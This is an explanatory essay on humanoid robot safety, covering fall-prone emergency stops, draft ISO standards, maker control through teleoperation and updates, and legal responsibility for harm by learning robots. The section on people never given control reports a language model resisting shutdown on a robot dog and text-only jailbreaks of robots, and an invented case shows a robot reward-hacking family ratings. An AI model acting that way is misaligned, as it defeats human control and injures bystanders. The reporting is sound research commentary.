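A robot arm bolted to a factory floor is easy to stop because it stays where it is once the brakes lock its joints and the power goes off. A humanoid stays upright only because a controller keeps adjusting its joints. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineers' association IEEE, points out that a humanoid isn't necessarily safe even with every joint locked and the power off, because a locked pose is generally unstable.

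Walking makes this worse. Engineers can calculate the instantaneous capture point, which is where a robot would have to put its foot to come to rest. In the simplest model, the point lies ahead of the robot's centre of mass by a distance of

x = v × √(h/g)

where v is the walking speed, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. If the centre of mass is 0.9 metres up and the robot walks at 1 metre a second, x is about 0.30 metres. If the front of its foot reaches only 0.15 metres ahead, the robot can't stop without another step. Cutting the power prevents that step, so the robot falls forward. At 0.4 metres a second, x is 0.12 metres and the robot can stop on the foot it is standing on, but only if its motors keep working.

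The average humanoid in the study group's survey is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms. If one fell like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 25 kilometres an hour. A real robot would bend and probably land more slowly, but it could still trap a toddler or a pet. 1X's NEO weighs less than half as much, and 1X is one of only two makers in the survey that don't cover their robots in hard material.

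Machine-safety standards distinguish three kinds of stop:

| Stop | What happens | Effect on a walking humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Category 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | It falls |
| Category 1 | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off | It stays put only if it first reaches a pose that needs no power, such as sitting |
| Category 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | It can stand still for as long as its controller works |

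An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, so it always ends with the power off. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, written by a supplier, warns that a category 0 stop can cause a fall more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

A red button that cuts the power doesn't depend on software, so a person can stop a robot whatever its learned policy would have done next. But a humanoid that has to sit down before its power is cut needs working sensors, motors and balance software after somebody presses the button. If one of those is faulty, the stop may fail too. Engineers can put the sitting-down routine in a separate controller that the learned policy can't alter, though that controller still has to balance the robot.

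This also makes a humanoid's stop hard to certify. Engineers usually rate a safety device by how often it fails dangerously per hour of use, which works well for a relay. But a humanoid can fall when no part has failed, because its balance also depends on the floor, its load and whether anyone bumps into it. Prather and Keller found no published standard test designed for humanoids, and think robot engineers should borrow from safety assessments of driverless cars, which also cover what the car does when every part is working.

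Keeping people at a distance would avoid some of these problems, but is impractical in a home. Prather and Keller give the example of a zone whose radius equals the robot's height. When someone enters it, the robot stands still in a pose from which it would fall away from them. For NEO, that zone would cover almost 9 square metres, the whole of a small kitchen, so the robot would have to stand still whenever its owner came in.

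### How makers are trying to replace the red button

Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the American robot maker Agility Robotics, told an industry audience that humanoids didn't even have a basic red-button stop, according to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025). She also said that no humanoid was "cooperatively safe", meaning able to share a space with people as long as the robots and people don't handle the same things. Agility's own Digit robots worked behind barriers at the time.

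In September 2026 Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work alongside people. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot can stop or sit when people come close, and gives visible and audible warnings before it moves. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* says Agility wants graded responses in place of a single off switch. Digit 5 moves aside or waits when someone is in the distance, and may sit down when someone is very near. But it uses AI and cameras to recognise people, so if it misses somebody, it may not begin the safe response. Customers get early access in the first half of 2027, so the design has no record in ordinary use yet.

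Other makers have chosen different remedies. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* describes an 80-kilogram humanoid from the German company Neura Robotics that first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. The Californian company Dexmate gives its robots wheels and puts the battery in the base, so that they stay upright without power. This is probably the most dependable solution, although a robot on wheels will struggle with stairs. Humanoid makers told Mint that they knew of nobody seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid, but this is weak evidence of safety while so many of these machines work behind barriers or perform in shows.

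Plant operators also have to decide how a robot should stop in each job. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams should define approved "exit states" for a robot that loses its authorisation to act. For instance, a robot holding an empty box can stand still, but one holding a pan of hot oil should probably put it down first.

### What ISO 25785-1 would cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a standard for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The draft, ISO/CD 25785-1, covers two-legged and four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels. It sets safety requirements for all significant hazards, in normal use and in misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee. ISO's summary doesn't prescribe a particular way of stopping. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in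 the drafting, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the group wants to avoid overly prescriptive rules. The final text may well therefore set goals and leave the method to makers.

The standard would fill a gap. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude balancing robots, while those for industrial robots don't deal with the risks of moving around. But the draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It doesn't cover household robots, or robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. For homes, ISO refers makers to ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots. According to Prather and Keller, that standard includes instructions to minimise overturning and falling, and refers makers to stability tests for wheelchairs. It has nothing specific to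 robots that balance by stepping.

ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries had joined by early 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). ISO lists the draft at stage 30.20, meaning that committee consultation has begun. The committee was still reviewing it when Agility launched Digit 5 in September, and 89 member countries have yet to vote on it. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at an American automation trade association, told ZDNet Korea that the group aims to publish in about May 2028. She added that the standard won't be law, but companies will have to follow it if customers or regulators demand certification.

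The robots may arrive before the standard does. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expected humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months of October 2026, or by April 2028. The timing hardly matters for NEO, because the standard doesn't cover homes.

### Steering by appointment

A teleoperator can correct a robot without stopping it. The owner of a NEO robot decides when and in which rooms a 1X employee may do this, and The Robot Report adds that the robot can blur people's faces. Under these terms, no 1X employee should control the robot unless the owner has booked a session.

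But 1X writes the software that requests approval, blurs faces and keeps the robot out of closed rooms, so 1X could also change that software. An owner can lock the bathroom door to keep everyone out, including 1X, but a no-go zone in an app works only as long as 1X's software enforces it. The owner would also struggle to notice a breach, since software presumably controls the robot's warning lights too.

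Refusing teleoperation also has a drawback, because an owner who turns down every session might have paid $20,000 for a robot that does rather little. 1X promises early owners of NEO only "basic autonomy", with abilities that grow over time. In its early announcements, the company promised that NEO would open doors, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* notes that 1X hadn't specified which functions would work fully autonomously at launch. 1X has commercial reasons to encourage the sessions, since they produce training data and could bring in regular income.

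### Software updates and fleets that stand still

An update continues to affect what a robot does after the operator has stopped work, and a company can send the same update to every robot it controls. Robotaxis provide better evidence of how this works than household robots do, because they have been on public roads for years and American regulators publish their recalls.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over to get out of traffic, as Cruise's engineers had designed it to do after some collisions, and dragged her about 6 metres. California stopped the fleet by suspending Cruise's permits for driverless operation. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would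 stay still after a crash like this one.

A company can use a software recall to change all its cars quickly, but the change may not fix the fault, and the company may need outsiders to discover this. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, recalled more than 3,000 robotaxis in December 2025 because some had passed school buses stopped with their lights flashing. Waymo had already updated the software in November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after that update.

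The same month, Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco after a power cut on 20 December darkened many traffic lights. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that so many requests arrived at once that some replies came late, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

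In a hypothetical fleet, 40 employees who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 80 requests a minute, which is plenty on a normal day. But if 800 cars send a request at the same moment, the last one waits ten minutes in the junction. The off-switch game is a poor guide to a fleet in a blackout because it has only one robot and one person, who is free to answer. Passengers couldn't help either, because they had no authority to confirm that the car should go.

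Waymo designed the check to be cautious, and each car that waited was doing what the company intended. The trouble was that too many cars were waiting for too few people. A fleet of household robots that checked with their maker before doing anything risky could stall in the same way during a storm, when some owners might need them most.

### When the servers close

A maker can also disable a robot without meaning to. Moxie was an $800 companion robot for children, and its buyers included parents of autistic children. In December 2024 its American maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* explained that the lead investor in a funding round had withdrawn at the last minute, and warned that Moxie would probably stop working within days. The robots weren't broken, but they relied on Embodied's servers, which depended on money from an investor most owners had presumably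 never heard of.

Buyers could easily have underestimated this dependence. When Moxie was new, IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* reported that 90 percent of the processing took place on the robot. If that was still true in 2024, losing the other 10 percent was enough to end the conversations that families had bought Moxie for. The share of computing that a robot does on board is therefore a poor guide to what it can do alone. NEO might still be able to pick up a mug without the outside computers that interpret speech, but not understand a spoken request for one.

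Embodied released OpenMoxie, software that Moxie's owners could run on a home computer in place of the company's servers. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* told them to install the latest update on the robot first, because the servers would close by 30 January. Those who switched had more control over Moxie than before, because no company could shut down their server. But the option depended on a failing company's goodwill, and on owners reading their email in time and being able to set up the software. Owners who didn't turn on their Moxie that month may have missed the chance.

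### What the robot sends back

Data from a robot gives its maker power because it reveals information about the household and can be used to shape later versions of the robot's control policy. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot*, Embodied could collect data on what a child said to its robot Moxie and whether the child hugged it, and could keep its own conclusions about the child's development. Families could at least read Moxie's privacy policy.

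Owners of Unitree's G1 humanoid may not have known that it was sending information to outside servers. In September 2025 the security researcher Víctor Mayoral-Vilches and two colleagues reported that a G1 they examined sent information about its condition every five minutes without notifying the user. Mayoral-Vilches's company sells robot security, so he has an interest in finding problems, but other people with a G1 can check the traffic. The traffic alone doesn't show what the recipient did with the information. Owners could have prevented the transmissions by keeping the robot off the internet, but those who didn't know about them had no reason to do so.

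Governments worry that a foreign state could use such access, and they have mostly responded by restricting sales. In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones, which keeps those models from being sold in America. People could keep flying the drones they already owned. The US Commerce Department had opened an investigation in September into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security.

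A sales ban protects future buyers, but it leaves existing robots connected to their makers. It also depends on the maker's nationality, although a domestic company with the same access could misuse it too. Supporters can reply that a domestic court can order a domestic company to stop, whereas a foreign government might order a foreign one to continue. That is a good reason to treat the two differently, but requiring every maker to disclose its connections to its robots and let owners close them would help in both cases.

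### People who were never given control

Intruders can exploit the connections that makers use. Security researchers reported in 2025 that outsiders could have reached the cameras and controls of Unitree's Go1 robot dogs. They counted 1,919 of these robots. Research on humanoids has paid less attention to such intrusions than to collisions and falls. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety.

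People can also misuse a robot without breaking into it. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* reports that researchers used text alone to get a range of AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things. An owner can limit who talks to a robot at home, but a shop or a hospital can't easily do so.

The software that runs a robot might interfere with a stop. In a small demonstration, Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* found that a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Unclear instructions may explain this, as *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argued about the group's earlier tests. Whatever the cause, designers can prevent the model from interfering with the stop and, on a humanoid, with the controller that sits the robot down.

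### Controllable, but by whom?

A robot is controllable if somebody can stop or change it. It is under its owner's control only if the owner can do so without the maker's help and, if necessary, against its wishes. Moxie was controllable until its servers closed, but its maker, Embodied, had that control. Waymo's cars are highly controllable, but their passengers control almost nothing except the destination.

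Owners shouldn't necessarily win every dispute with the maker. An owner who could refuse all updates could keep a robot with a fault that endangers visitors, and one who could remove the limit on grip force could injure a child. Makers have a strong case for imposing safety corrections, but it is much harder to justify their preventing an owner from stopping the robot, disconnecting it or finding out what data it sends.

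Testers would have to try controlling a robot under bad conditions to show that control holds. Koetsier points out that a polished demonstration shows only what a robot can do when everything is favourable. Independent testers could press the stop button while a humanoid was carrying a load, turning or standing on a rug, and also with one sensor disabled, then record how long it took to settle and whether it fell. A few successes would prove little, because even if the true rate of falls were 1%, testers would have about a 5% chance of seeing none in 300 stops (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). They would therefore need about 300 stops without a fall to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%. They would also have to repeat the tests after any update that affected balance.

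Other forms of control over a robot need different tests. Testers could unplug the router halfway through a chore and see whether NEO finished safely, stopped safely or froze mid-task, still holding a pan. They could compare the data leaving the robot with what its maker says it sends. A fleet operator could rehearse a blackout and measure how long the slowest request waits. A maker could show that an owner can restore the previous version after a bad update, and could leave the server software with a third party who would release it if the company failed. The simplest test, which an owner could do alone, is to refuse one teleoperation session and one optional update and see what the robot will still do the next morning.

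## Who answers for harm done by a learning robot

A robot can pass all these tests and still hurt somebody before anyone stops it. The injured person may want money for the hospital bill, an explanation, punishment for whoever was careless, and assurance that the robot won't do it again. Different people may be responsible for meeting these demands, and some demands may be nobody's responsibility.

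Much of the debate goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which argued that learning machines will do harm for which people can't fairly hold anyone responsible.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

With ordinary products, responsibility follows control. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, the user is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This works because both of them know what a candle is supposed to do. Matthias thinks learning machines break the arrangement, for these reasons:

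1. People can fairly hold someone responsible for an outcome only if that person had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. A programmer who writes every line has this control. One who trains a neural network can't read what it has stored, and can only test it from outside.
3. A machine that keeps learning in use gets part of its behaviour from its surroundings and the people it meets, which its programmer can't predict.
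4. Learning by trial and error requires errors, so the maker has to permit some.
5. Often nobody can supervise the machine, because it is too fast, has better information or would cost too much to watch.
6. Society won't give up such machines, since simpler ones can't do the same work.
7. So learning machines will do harm that no person sufficiently controlled, and blaming someone for it would be unjust.

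One of his examples is an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that can change how it walks. It learns that galloping saves battery power, and one day it gallops into a small child. Neither the manufacturer nor the parents, who only switched the toy on, chose to make it gallop.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which doesn't specify what the person must have controlled. Sony wouldn't have controlled the gallop, but it would have controlled the decision to sell families with small children a dog that could change its gait and had no speed limit. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might similarly be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

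He gives less weight to statistics. Knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will, so he thinks the figure doesn't help assign responsibility. But if a maker knows that one robot dog in 10,000 will learn to gallop, and it sells 50,000, it should expect about five to gallop. It can't predict which homes will get them, but few people would excuse a food company for shipping a contaminated batch because it couldn't predict who would fall ill.

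The third and fourth premises depend on where the learning happens. The imagined dog learns in its own home. Most of the robots described so far learn at the company, which keeps a good deal of control because it can test a new version before releasing it. Wang's fleet of Agibot robots is more like the dog, since nobody had to approve each update.

Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, though the law often makes people pay for harm they couldn't have prevented. He told The Irish Times (2023) that there was still no accepted solution to the gap and that it had become part of a wider responsibility crisis.

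### Weapons that choose for themselves

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, took the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. If a human pilot did this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime. Sparrow considered three people or things that might take the pilot's place:

- The programmers may have warned the army about the system's limits, and a truly autonomous system will make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged.
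- The commander sent the aircraft out but didn't choose the target. The more the aircraft decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander.
- The aircraft itself can't be a proper object of punishment, because it can't suffer.

Sparrow held that fighting a war justly requires somebody who can answer for each wrongful killing, and concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

Sparrow's argument doesn't apply to the Ukrainian drones described earlier, because a pilot marks the target and can answer for the choice. It is also weaker if the weapon is unreliable, because a commander who knows that it sometimes attacks surrendering soldiers, and launches it near some, is reckless in the ordinary sense. The argument is strongest when the weapon nearly always complies with the laws of war, so that launching it is reasonable, but it then does something terrible. Even then, a critic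 could call the resulting deaths an accident, and Sparrow needs to explain why an accident caused by a machine's choice is worse than one caused by a faulty fuse.

### Whether the gap exists, and whether it matters

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think that talk of a single gap hides several problems. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) separate them:

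- *Culpability.* Nobody deserves blame or punishment for the harm.
- *Moral accountability.* Nobody involved can explain to the people affected why it happened.
- *Public accountability.* Officials can't explain or justify to the public a decision that a machine shaped.
- *Active responsibility.* Engineers and users don't see it as their job to prevent the harm in the first place.

It helps to separate explaining an accident, preventing another and assigning blame, because the remedies differ. Better records might let a maker explain an accident for which nobody deserves punishment. Clearer duties for engineers might prevent another accident even if it remains unsettled who was to blame for the earlier one.

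Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that no such gap exists. He sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices, including demanding reasons, expressing anger and correcting behaviour, and he thinks people can extend it to new technology. People can indeed demand reasons from a company and correct a robot by retraining it. But Matthias was asking whether anyone deserves blame for the harm, and the ability to respond in these ways does not answer that question.

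In 2022, Peter Königs asked defenders of the responsibility gap to say exactly when one opens, since using an unpredictable machine doesn't by itself remove a person's responsibility for using it. He also asked why a gap would be bad. People already live with harm that is nobody's fault, such as storm damage, and a state can compensate victims and require safety measures without finding someone to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* similarly argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a gap, and that one wouldn't have to be a problem if they did.

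John Danaher had already suggested one reason to worry in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). When something that seems to act for itself causes harm, people look for someone to punish. A robot is an unsuitable target, and its makers may have done nothing to deserve punishment. Danaher thought this unmet wish to punish might lead people to punish a scapegoat or lose faith in the law, though he also saw an opportunity for reformers who want less retribution. Königs could reply that wanting to punish someone doesn't show that anyone has escaped deserved punishment, but scapegoats would be in danger even if that wish were unjustified.

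### A claimed proof of impossibility

In April 2026 the argument acquired a theorem. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that in some groups of people and machines no one can divide responsibility legitimately. They require four things of any division:

- Only those whose actions affected the outcome get a share.
- Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome.
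- At least one share is above some minimum.
- The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to loops in which people and machines influence each other, such as an owner who corrects a robot and a robot that adapts to the corrections. Each machine gets two scores between 0 and 1, one for how much it acts outside human approval and one for how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's. Multiplying them gives its compound autonomy. Call the lowest value in the loop Λ. According to the paper, nobody in the loop can then predict certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the loop has *n* members, their shares add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever

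Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

In a loop of one owner and one robot, the threshold is 0.5. If the robot's scores are 0.9 and 0.8, Λ is 0.72, and the owner and the robot can each hold a share of at most 0.28. Their shares total at most 0.56, so neither can take the remaining 0.44.

The algebra is correct, but the second and fourth requirements conflict even when no machines are involved. Suppose a man fires a rifle over a town, with a 1% chance of hitting someone, and hits someone. His share can't exceed 1%, and nobody else fired, so at least 99% of the responsibility is left unassigned. By this standard, nobody could divide the responsibility for an ordinary shooting. The paper avoids the problem below its threshold only by assuming that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1.

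The limit of 1 − Λ is also doubtful. If a robot spills crumbs on 99 days out of 100, its owner can predict crumbs tomorrow with 99% confidence without knowing anything about its beliefs. The limit of 0.28 would rule out such confidence. A formula in the paper's appendix includes how common the outcome is, but the final limit does not.

Courts don't impose the four requirements together. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect it didn't foresee, and when several people cause one injury, many legal systems let the victim claim full compensation from any one of them. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention the second practice as a model for sharing responsibility above their threshold. They also say the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

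None of the paper's three worked examples crosses the threshold of 0.667. A hospital system scores 0.175, a trading system scores 0.621, and a government office has no loop. The trading system crosses the threshold only when its autonomy is raised. The paper also tests the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but acknowledges that this checks the model's consistency, not whether it fits real systems. The theorem therefore adds little to the dispute. It assumes that responsibility can't exceed foresight, which is close to the premise that critics of the gap reject.

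### Blame for the nearest human

Even if there is no responsibility gap, the wrong person may be blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator with little control over an automated system may likewise absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

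On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator behind the wheel, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that she had been looking at her phone.

The NTSB also found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded her earlier path each time, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Uber hadn't designed it to expect pedestrians away from crossings. The company had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, and had added a one-second delay before hard braking to reduce false alarms. It had also cut the operators in each car from two to one.

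Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Another prosecutor charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, which she could probably have avoided if she had been attentive. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing causes, but only Vasquez, the operator, received a criminal sentence. People are bad at monitoring a machine that almost never requires them to intervene, and a company that relies on them to do it should expect lapses.

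A teleoperator steering a household robot when it drops a pan could be blamed even if a connection delay caused the accident, because the company's records would show who was in control. The Israeli officers who said they spent 20 seconds approving a name would also be easy to blame for a system's mistake.

### Whom people blame in experiments

*Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, examined how people divide blame between humans and machines. Participants read about a pedestrian killed by a car with a main driver and a second driver who could step in. Either driver could be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person. Awad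 and his colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation.

A car's name and voice can also affect how much people blame it for a crash. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Adam Waytz and colleagues put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove a normal car, some had a car that steered itself, and some had the same self-steering car with a name, Iris, and a human voice. Everyone then had a crash caused by another driver. People blamed the self-steering car more than the normal one, but they blamed it less when it had the name and voice. A maker who gives a robot a friendly voice may therefore reduce how much people blame it without making it safer.

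Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012) had 40 students play a game with a humanoid robot called Robovie, which miscounted their score and cost them a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. On average, they held it less accountable than they would a person, but more than a vending machine. So some people will put part of the blame on a robot, which leaves less for the company that trained it. But losing $20 is a mild harm, and people who had lost a relative might respond differently.

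### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Florida jury has considered a real case in which a person and a machine both made mistakes. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S at about 62 miles an hour in Key Largo, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection into an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

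Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that *Benavides* was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. Benavides Leon hadn't bought the car, read its warnings or chosen to rely on it.

The plaintiffs said Autopilot had three design defects: McGee could use it on a road it wasn't suited for, it checked his attention through his hands on the wheel instead of with a camera, and its emergency braking responded only to objects in the car's own lane. They also said Tesla hadn't warned drivers adequately. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) replied that McGee had overridden the cruise control by keeping his foot on the accelerator, and that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

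In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to McGee. It put Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla's share was $23.1 million. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla also owed $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The jury's division of responsibility fits Awad's finding, though a single verdict can't confirm it.

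Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal has become a dispute about how liability affects new technology. In July, the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) called large verdicts like this one an "innovation tax" and argued that a company shouldn't owe more because it offered one safety feature without adding others. It also warned that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for imaginary hazards. *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026) reported that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers answered that liability rewards safer products. Both effects are plausible, and we can't measure which is stronger from one verdict.

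Florida's attorney general wants the court to reverse the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That limit would reduce them to about $128 million. In September the plaintiffs argued that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee had a misleading impression of Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November Tesla again urged the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The court had not yet ruled.

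If the verdict against Tesla survives, it will show that a jury can hold a company responsible without finding that anyone there foresaw the crash. But the jurors could point to features that Tesla's engineers had decided to leave out, and didn't have to judge harmful behavior that a machine had learned after its sale. Florida law makes it harder to hold a company responsible for such behavior, because it judges a design by the technical knowledge available when the product was made.

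### European and British rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, deals with learning after sale. It applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, through the national laws of the member states. An injured person has to show a defect, damage and a link between them, but doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. For a learning robot, these provisions matter most:

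- **Software.** Software is a product, so the developer of a robot's policy can be liable as well as the maker of its body.
- **Continued learning.** A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes.
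- **Control through updates.** A maker keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, directly or through someone else. The court can then judge the product by its condition when that control ended, instead of on the day of sale.
- **Defences.** A maker can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist at the time of sale. It can't do so if the defect came from software, or from missing safety updates, within its control. It can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence.
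- **Evidence.** Courts can order a maker to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

For compensation, the directive nearly reverses the argument for a responsibility gap. Matthias thought a maker couldn't be liable for behaviour it was unable to predict, but under the directive a robot's unpredictability counts against its maker. The directive covers only death, injury, damage to private property and lost personal data. If NEO hides a bill and the owner has to pay a late fee, the owner will need some other law to recover the money.

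The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027, is meant to prevent harm. It covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", including those that keep learning. Before selling them, makers must consider the hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves in the intended way. The control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. If machine learning performs a safety function, such as detecting people, an independent body must assess that system.

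The regulation may not cover every household robot. It excludes domestic appliances that fall under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment, and a maker could argue that a laundry-folding humanoid is one. The independent assessment also applies only to safety functions, so a policy that learns to tidy wouldn't need it.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the crumple zone more directly, though only for road vehicles. It makes a company responsible for how an authorised car drives itself. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, but must still respond if the car signals them to take over. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. A similar rule for household robots would protect an owner who was in the room but had no realistic chance to step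 in.

### An invented case

Suppose a family in Ghent buys a household robot in March 2027, and its maker can send it updates at any time. Every evening the family rates its work, and it adjusts its policy overnight. They give it more stars when it clears the table quickly, so it learns to cut close behind people's chairs. By July it is brushing against people as it passes, which the children find funny. In October it knocks over a 74-year-old neighbour, who breaks her hip. Her losses come to €60,000.

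The maker would say that its robot was slow and careful when it left the factory and that the family taught it to hurry. Under the directive, this defence would probably fail, because the learned policy is software and the maker still had control. A court would very likely find that people are entitled to expect a robot to keep its distance from them whatever ratings it gets. The maker would also struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the problem, since researchers had been publishing examples of reward hacking for years. The maker presumably has the robot's records, and the court could order it to hand them over.

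The family were careless too, because they had noticed the habit and kept rewarding it. That wouldn't reduce what the maker owes the neighbour, although the maker might recover some of it from the family under Belgian law. If liability were divided as in *Benavides*, the maker would instead owe the neighbour about €20,000, and she would have to recover the other €40,000 from the family. If the robot had injured one of the parents who rated it, the court could reduce the award for that parent's own fault.

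Small changes to the facts would make the case harder. If the maker had sent a fix in August and the family hadn't installed it, the maker wouldn't be liable for a missing update. The neighbour could still argue that a robot able to learn the habit was defective from the start, but it is uncertain how courts will treat that argument. If the family had disconnected the robot in April, the parties would have to argue about whether the maker could still supply updates and so still had control. An owner who refuses updates can therefore weaken the claim of a person harmed by the robot, even though that person had no say in the decision.

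If the Machinery Regulation covers the robot, the neighbour can also point to the maker's duty to keep it within a defined movement space. A court can presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the neighbour suffered.

None of this identifies anyone who deserves punishment. The engineers chose a rating system that could reward haste, and the family enjoyed a joke too long. A prosecutor would have to prove that a particular person was criminally negligent. The neighbour can probably get an explanation, because the ratings show what the robot learned from. For a broken hip, many people would accept money, an explanation and a corrected robot. If she had died, her family might well want someone punished even though no one clearly deserved it, which is the retribution gap that Danaher described. The parents next door would be the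 easiest people to blame.

### Robots as legal persons

Another proposal is to make the robot itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", which would require them to pay for damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and the Commission didn't take up the idea.

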